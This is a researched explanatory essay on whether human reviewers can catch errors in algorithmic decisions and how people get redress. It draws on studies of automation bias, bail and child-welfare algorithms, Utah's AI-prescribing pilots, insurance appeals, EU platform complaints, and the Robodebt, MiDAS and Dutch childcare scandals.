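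Some people have the opposite tendency, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They ignore a machine's output after seeing it make mistakes, even if the machine is more accurate than they are. They do this more when they see the same mistake repeatedly, and less when they have some control over the output. A caseworker who distrusted the fraud score would clear some honest claimants, but also fraudsters the software had correctly flagged.

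De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do. If that pattern holds generally, caseworkers may follow a fraud score too readily, while college staff may too readily dismiss a prediction about who will finish a course. The EU's AI Act names only automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of that choice in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Reviewers trained only to avoid trusting the machine too much could wrongly dismiss its output more often.

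### Noticing which outputs are wrong

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as in most human review.

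On average, the combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a human made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

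| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, cannot reliably tell when the AI has misjudged one.

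Averages like these can hide successful corrections. With the hotel reviews, the AI alone got 73 out of 100 right, and people using it got 69. For example, they might have corrected 6 of its 27 mistakes but changed 10 correct answers to wrong ones. An organisation that cared only about the total would use the AI alone, but someone whose case was among the 27 would still want a person to look at it.

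Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis limited to generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and calculated the results, which will be updated as new studies appear. The first release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

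The newer experiments confirm the older pattern, although the AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. The researchers treat both findings as ideas to test, since experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways.

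Laboratory participants usually have little at stake, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced evidence from real work. Since August 2016, staff who answer the child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls when deciding whether to send someone to investigate. When the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

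Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for facts about some families, such as past involvement with child welfare, so staff had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did in 11,802 cases.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case or provided services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others, so staff seem to have chosen the right cases to investigate.

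Scores that were too high are closer to Agnes's problem, and the evidence that staff corrected them is weaker. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those given the label by mistake, so they resisted mistaken labels slightly more often. Some investigations of wrongly labelled families may still have been right, because the caller may have described something alarming and the "true" score is also only a prediction. Below the highest scores, staff showed no clear sign of recognising overestimates.

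The study shows that experienced staff can catch a machine's errors in real cases, even when overruling it takes extra effort. It is less reassuring for people whom software wrongly flags, because a cautious reviewer finds it easier to flag someone new than to clear someone already flagged.

### What the reviewer knows and the model does not

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the Allegheny staff did well partly because they could still open the county's records and see the correct history behind a wrong score. The staff had also listened to the call and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse, but the researchers could not test this.

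Research on bail judges shows that extra information does not always help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

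A judge might overrule the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, which would not make her a worse predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 83 ranked safest by the algorithm would have missed court or faced a new arrest. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. But they did this by plotting misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extending the line to a release rate of 100%.

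By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin to decide which cases to overrule. On average, judges' decisions increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The more accurate and less accurate judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, so the difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even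 though one memorable case is almost no guide to the next defendant.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a judge's discretion improves predictions, but weaker evidence about what a careful review could achieve. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. They were also predicting the future, whereas a caseworker can check Agnes's income against her payslips.

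### Why people overrule the software

Reviewers' incentives also matter. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges expect less blame for a mistake if an algorithm recommended the decision.

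A fraud flag would create the opposite pressure. A caseworker who stops an honest claimant's rent support can point to her score, but he has no such excuse if he clears a flagged claimant who turns out to be a fraudster. The office may never learn that it wrongly stopped someone's support, because an honest claimant who gives up looks much like a fraudster who has stopped claiming.

Other people overrule software for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment on this with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and decided how much of an investment to pay back to a lender. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people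 and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed.

A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

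The professionals did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when an AI rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The AIs still influenced their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality, because the professionals still acted on their own preferences.

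Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results as algorithm aversion, but the results are also consistent with people ignoring much of the useful advice while still picking up some of the bias. The task was artificial and nobody had asked the participants to look for discrimination, so a trained reviewer with that job might do better. Thirteen of the professionals were also interviewed. They said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that individual reviewers are not enough and that organisations should also monitor the results of decisions made with AI.

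### Does review make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. An agency that could not defend letting software decide can still adopt it by promising that a human will check the results.

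The 760 honest claimants illustrate his point. The office had only a score against each of them until a caseworker confirmed it. Their protests now sound less believable, even though nobody has found any new evidence. The managers may also see less need to improve the model or change the threshold, although either change could help far more than 190 people.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and present evidence that its reviewers can oversee it, before the public reviews the plan. His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong if he means it to cover every setting, since the Allegheny staff did catch errors. But his proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because if review works in some offices and fails in others, each office should have to check whether its own review works.

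The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of another danger, which she called the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions suddenly had to take over. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' errors more than the design that had left them unprepared.

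Using an algorithm can leave the human to take the blame, as Elish expects, or shield him from it, as Albright suggests. A judge has high status and can cite the recommendation in his defence, whereas a junior caseworker who has signed hundreds of suspensions may be blamed by his managers because he signed them. The earlier argument for human decisions was that Agnes needs someone to answer for what happened to her. A caseworker who had two minutes and no access to her payslips can't really do that, and punishing him would not get the next claimant a better review.

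### Making a review worth having

These findings don't rule out a better kind of review, and several suggest what it would need. European law already has a test for whether human involvement is meaningful, but a reviewer with full legal authority may still miss most errors because of how the office organises their work.

The caseworker could judge the file before he sees the score. If he writes down that Agnes's income looks plausible and then learns that she scored 81, he has a disagreement to investigate. Otherwise, he may read her uneven income as confirmation of the score. But when the software is more accurate than he is, he may stick to a poor first judgement. The office could reduce that risk by sending disagreements to a second caseworker, who would also have the payslips.

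Careful review takes time. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green's remark that reviewers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases. Spending five minutes on each of the 1,350 flagged claimants would take about 113 hours, or three weeks' work for one person. Spending half an hour on each would take 18 weeks. An office that bought the software to save staff will be tempted to allow only five minutes, which is hardly enough to read a set of payslips, let alone phone an employer.

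Reviewers must also be able to overrule the software in practice. In Allegheny, caseworkers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case the software had marked as mandatory, but not to confirm it, so agreeing with the software was easier. A benefits office could require a short written reason for either decision. It could also tell caseworkers that nobody will punish them for clearing someone on reasonable evidence, even if that person later turns out to have cheated.

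Managers can test whether reviewers notice errors by planting some. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The benefits office could invent 50 honest claimants with high fraud scores and mix their files with the real ones. If caseworkers cleared only 10 of them, the office could estimate that its review catches 20% of such errors, give or take about 11 percentage points. It would have to plant fraudulent files too, since a caseworker who cleared everybody would otherwise get a perfect mark. The planted files must also resemble real mistakes, because obviously absurd ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

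Records of overrides would help the office learn from real cases. It could compare the claimants caseworkers cleared with those they did not, check a random sample of both groups more thoroughly, and look for patterns such as leniency towards people of the caseworker's own nationality. Judging individual caseworkers this way is harder. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, but their estimates were still generally too imprecise to assess a particular judge reliably.

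Feedback may be the most useful measure. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers about twice as often. Benefits staff seldom get feedback unless someone appeals, so planted files could also serve as training if the office told staff soon afterwards what they had missed. But the puzzle experiments lasted only one session, and the Allegheny researchers could not vary the working conditions they thought had helped. Offices that adopt these measures should therefore test them, for example by letting a random half of their caseworkers see the score only at the end.

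### Review that loosens in stages

Utah is testing an approach in which human review becomes lighter as experience with the software grows. In a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026, AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults, who pay $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their faces. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians review the AI's work in three stages.

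According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every acne prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients can reach a clinician online at any hour, that patients who do not improve move on to a clinician, and that the company sends the state monthly reports.

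Full review makes sense at the start, when people know least about how the software behaves with real patients. It also focuses physicians' attention on a manageable number of cases, whereas asking them to approve thousands of nearly identical prescriptions would invite automation bias.

However, a hundred patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, the first 100 patients would have a 90% chance of including no such case, and the first 600 a 55% chance. Nolla also tested its AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. That figure would mean more if the clinicians chose a treatment before they saw the AI's choice. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians agree with one another.

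Utah has made that comparison in an older pilot, which began in January 2026 and uses Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the AI generally erred on the side of caution. This pilot also relaxes review in stages, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients' renewals immediately and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every request.

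In April the medical board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In May the campaign group Public Citizen objected to such designs in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that difficult cases go to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human review.

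The purpose of review changes as review becomes less strict. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second, she can only correct it afterwards, which may be acceptable for a cream that irritates someone's skin for a day. In the third, the weekly sample serves mainly to estimate how often the AI makes mistakes, and it will not include most patients who receive a bad prescription.

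A benefits office that copied the third stage would find it harder to defend, because someone can lose her home after a few weeks without rent support. Checking one suspension in 20 would give the office a fair idea of how many honest people its software was flagging. But its caseworkers would see only about 48 of the 950, and the others would get a human review only if they asked for one.

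## Who appeals, how often do they win, and what happens when redress fails?

In the benefits office example, caseworkers cleared 190 of the honest claimants the software had flagged, and the other 760 lost their rent support. Redress means putting such a mistake right. A claimant has to learn about the decision and her right to challenge it, and then appeal in time. Someone has to review her case and reverse the decision. The office then has to restore her payments, pay what it owes her and correct her record.

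People drop out at every stage. Suppose half of the 760 realise that they can appeal, and one in ten of those does. That makes 38 appeals, or 5% of the 760. If 80% of the appeals succeed, the office corrects about 30 decisions, and about 730 people remain without their rent support. A reviewer who never made a mistake would help only eight more people. If 20% of the 760 appealed instead of 5%, and 80% of appeals still succeeded, the office would help about 90 more.

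Winning may not undo the harm either. If Agnes gets her money back after three months, she may still owe her landlord late fees, and the person who decides her appeal may have no power to compensate her for them.

### Refused health care in the United States

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurers, which have to report them. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part, so they are evidence about redress but not about AI.

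Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for people on Medicare, the US federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The plans often require approval before treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. That makes about 380,000 reversals and about 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

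Appeals are much rarer in the plans people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million refused claims from providers in the insurers' networks. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that were appealed, although its counts give 63%. Customers then took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer.

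Many of these refusals were not worth contesting. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave, and lack of medical necessity only 5%. But ignorance probably explains some of the gap too. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of people with such plans knew they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Insurers may review their refusals more carefully if they expect someone else to check them. In 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Federal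 inspectors have suggested that this automatic review may explain the higher rate, but the three groups of plans also differ in their patients and treatments, so the comparison does not prove it.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

It is tempting to conclude that Medicare Advantage insurers get 80% of their refusals wrong, but the figure covers only the refusals that people appealed. Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right result, then

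ar ≤ share of all refusals that are wrong ≤ ar + (1 − a)

With *a* = 0.115 and *r* = 0.807, the true share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

How often unappealed refusals are wrong depends on who appeals. A doctor with a busy practice may appeal only when she expects to win, and in that case the refusals she does not appeal are more often correct. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or do not know that they can. A reversal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have left a document out of the original request.

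### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The same problem affects a widely repeated claim that an AI tool used by the insurer UnitedHealth has a "90% error rate". The tool, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing her with records of about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the figure to a lawsuit from November 2023. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appeals against coverage refusals based on the tool succeeded, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, they show only that at least about 0.18% of the refusals were wrong.

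The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes internal documents that set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. If staff followed that target, doctors would have had little influence over when their patients' cover ended.

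UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides who gets care. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that staff base coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided who is right. It dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The company's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions, so the case now depends on who made them. In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, how much money the company expected to save and whether it designed the tool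 to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the tool contributed, but other policies may have changed at the same time.

The families want to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and must ask the court's permission by 31 December 2026. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after it began. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect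 change a price regulators have approved. The defence could matter because the families want back some of the premiums they paid for the promised service.

### Complaints about social media

Social media companies handle far more complaints than insurers' appeals departments. Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform for free if it removes their post, suspends their account or refuses to remove something they reported. The text, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

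Very large platforms reported the results of 45.3 million such complaints in the second half of 2025 (Maynard, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*). Spending one minute on each would take about 840 full-time employees. The rule is therefore workable, but a platform could satisfy its wording with very brief human checks. In January 2026 the European Commission was asked how it enforces the rule (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026).

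The platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of those decisions. Among the largest video services, the rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok. Over a longer period, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the reversal rate at 30% of 165 million decisions. Platforms therefore corrected a large number of decisions, and most users would never have gone to court over a deleted video.

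Reversal rates are a poor guide to how often platforms make mistakes. TikTok reversed nearly half of the decisions that users complained about, yet Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content* reports that the company confirmed 97.6% of its automated removals as accurate in the same half-year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an error rate of 2.4% on about 105 million automated removals would mean 2.5 million mistakes, whereas TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints. The complaints also cover suspended accounts and rejected reports, which may explain the difference.

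Users who lose can take their dispute to an independent body without going to court. They did so 14,989 times in that half-year, or about once for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

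The centre could examine the content in only 2,907 of its 10,285 decisions. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these defaults as wins would give users a success rate of 88%, but most of those wins would be due to missing evidence. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes and examined fewer than 150. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not share users' data without an agreement that protected their privacy.

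The centre's decisions do not bind platforms, so a user can win and stay suspended. Eder, Russo and colleagues compare the results of several dispute bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. At User Rights, a body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work, users ultimately got what they wanted in 69% of cases about TikTok, 53% of those about LinkedIn and less than 7% of those about Meta's platforms.

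### Robodebt

From 2015 Australia's government used a scheme later known as Robodebt to look for people who had received too much in benefits. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the software compared the yearly income in her tax records with what she had reported. If the two did not match and she did not supply other evidence, it divided the yearly figure equally among 26 fortnights.

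Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she received benefits. The software would spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It would then flag her for hiding earnings while on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly.

She then had to prove the government wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she could not find them or did not reply, the government treated the average as her real income and demanded repayment. It could pass the debt to collectors or take the money from her tax refund.

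Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. But rulings at his level were not published and did not bind the government in other cases. The government could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which did publish its rulings. Instead it accepted the individual losses and kept sending demands to other people.

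Test cases in the Federal Court finally put the whole scheme at risk. In November 2019 the government conceded that its demand against Deanna Amato was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. A class action was already under way. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

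The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid an additional A$112 million. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt demands. In 2023 the commission found that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal", and that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

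### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she did not answer within ten days, or if the software classified her answers as unsatisfactory, it could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

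The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Someone accused of fraudulently taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds. In effect, she had to prove that she had not meant to deceive anyone.

Appeals failed as a remedy here mostly because people did not know they needed to appeal. The agency sent many questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. Some first heard of the accusation when their tax refund disappeared, after the 30-day limit for appeals had passed. People who appealed in time could win, but a win cleared only the person who had appealed.

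Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the US Department of Labor pressed the agency to change. The agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud that year and later rechecked its old cases. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but employees may also have handled different kinds of cases.

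The agency rechecked people who had never appealed, so these figures are much closer to a true error rate than the insurers' reversal rates are. The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court let claimants seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million. By then, nine years after MiDAS launched, some of the people accused had gone bankrupt.

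### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software helped choose whom officials investigated, but a harsh rule caused much of the harm. The tax administration paid parents childcare benefits in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor, and that it gave officials no reason for a high score.

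Parents had to prove they had paid their own share of the costs. If they could not account for part of it, the tax administration often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 might have to repay all €10,000. If officials decided the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused them an affordable repayment plan.

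Many parents appealed, but the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A judge could therefore believe everything a family said and still rule against them. In some cases, the tax administration also withheld relevant documents from parents and courts.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that many clients of one childminding agency had lost their benefits at the same time. It took her, journalists and a few members of parliament years to get the records. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. It had promised at least €30,000 to every recognised victim, and more to those with larger losses. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents, but many were still waiting for someone to assess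 their full losses.

### Correcting mistakes without waiting for an appeal

Hearing a claimant before deciding prevents harm that is hard to repair later. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required New York to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court refused to require the same for disability benefits. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards against the cost to the government.

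The benefits office could make a similar calculation. Suppose rent support is €600 a month, checking payslips takes two months, and 760 honest and 320 dishonest claimants remain. Paying everyone during the check would give €912,000 to honest claimants and €384,000 to dishonest ones, some of which the office might recover from the dishonest claimants. If it kept paying only the 5% who appealed, it would spend far less, but 722 honest people would lose their rent support immediately.

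A pause would have helped the Dutch parents less, because they would still have lost under the all-or-nothing rule. It would have helped people in Michigan only if they did not have to reply to notices they never saw to get it. The office can avoid that problem by sending every suspension to an independent reviewer, as happens with Medicare Advantage refusals after a failed appeal. At half an hour per case, reviewing all 1,080 suspensions would take 540 hours, compared with 27 hours if only 5% of claimants appealed.

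When similar cases are corrected automatically, one successful appeal can help many people. If Agnes proves that the software misread her two agencies' paydays, the office could search its records for others with the same pattern. If it found 150 of them among the 730, her appeal would help five times as many people as the 30 successful appeals did on their own. Some dishonest claimants might share the pattern, so the office would have to check each file or accept paying a few people wrongly.

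Institutions have a financial reason to avoid this, as Houston's school district did with its teachers' scores. The law could require an agency that loses a case either to appeal to a court that publishes its rulings or to apply the result to everyone in the same position. That requirement would have made Robodebt much harder to continue after March 2017. The royal commission made the more modest recommendation of publishing first-level rulings that raise important points of law or policy.

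A random audit can find mistakes that nobody has appealed. If the office rechecked a random 100 of its 1,080 suspensions and found 70 honest claimants, it could estimate that about 70% of all the suspensions were wrong, give or take nine percentage points. The recheck would take about 50 hours. But an audit doesn't restore anyone's payments by itself, and managers can ignore it, much as Australian officials carried on despite their lawyers' doubts. The audit needs to be backed by a rule that stops new suspensions when the error rate is too high.

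Regulators can demand internal records and punish an organisation without waiting for each person to complain. But they often act late, and their fines, such as the Dutch one against Uber, do not compensate victims. In December 2021, almost a year after the government had resigned, the Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of data about parents' nationality. The tax administration paid that fine to another part of the state.

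Group claims can compensate the people affected and spread the cost of lawyers and experts across thousands of people with small losses. They worked in Australia and Michigan, though only after years of litigation. Lawyers may take a share of the payout, and a settlement can leave the legal question undecided. The court must also find that the members' cases have enough in common, which is easier when one formula produced every debt than when doctors may have considered each patient separately.

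Since 2023, EU rules have let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR. Agnes could not use these rules against a benefits office. Countries differ in whether people have to sign up for a group claim. The Australian class action covered everyone affected unless they opted out, so people could receive money without filing anything. Where people have to opt in, those who never heard about the original decision are likely to miss the claim too.
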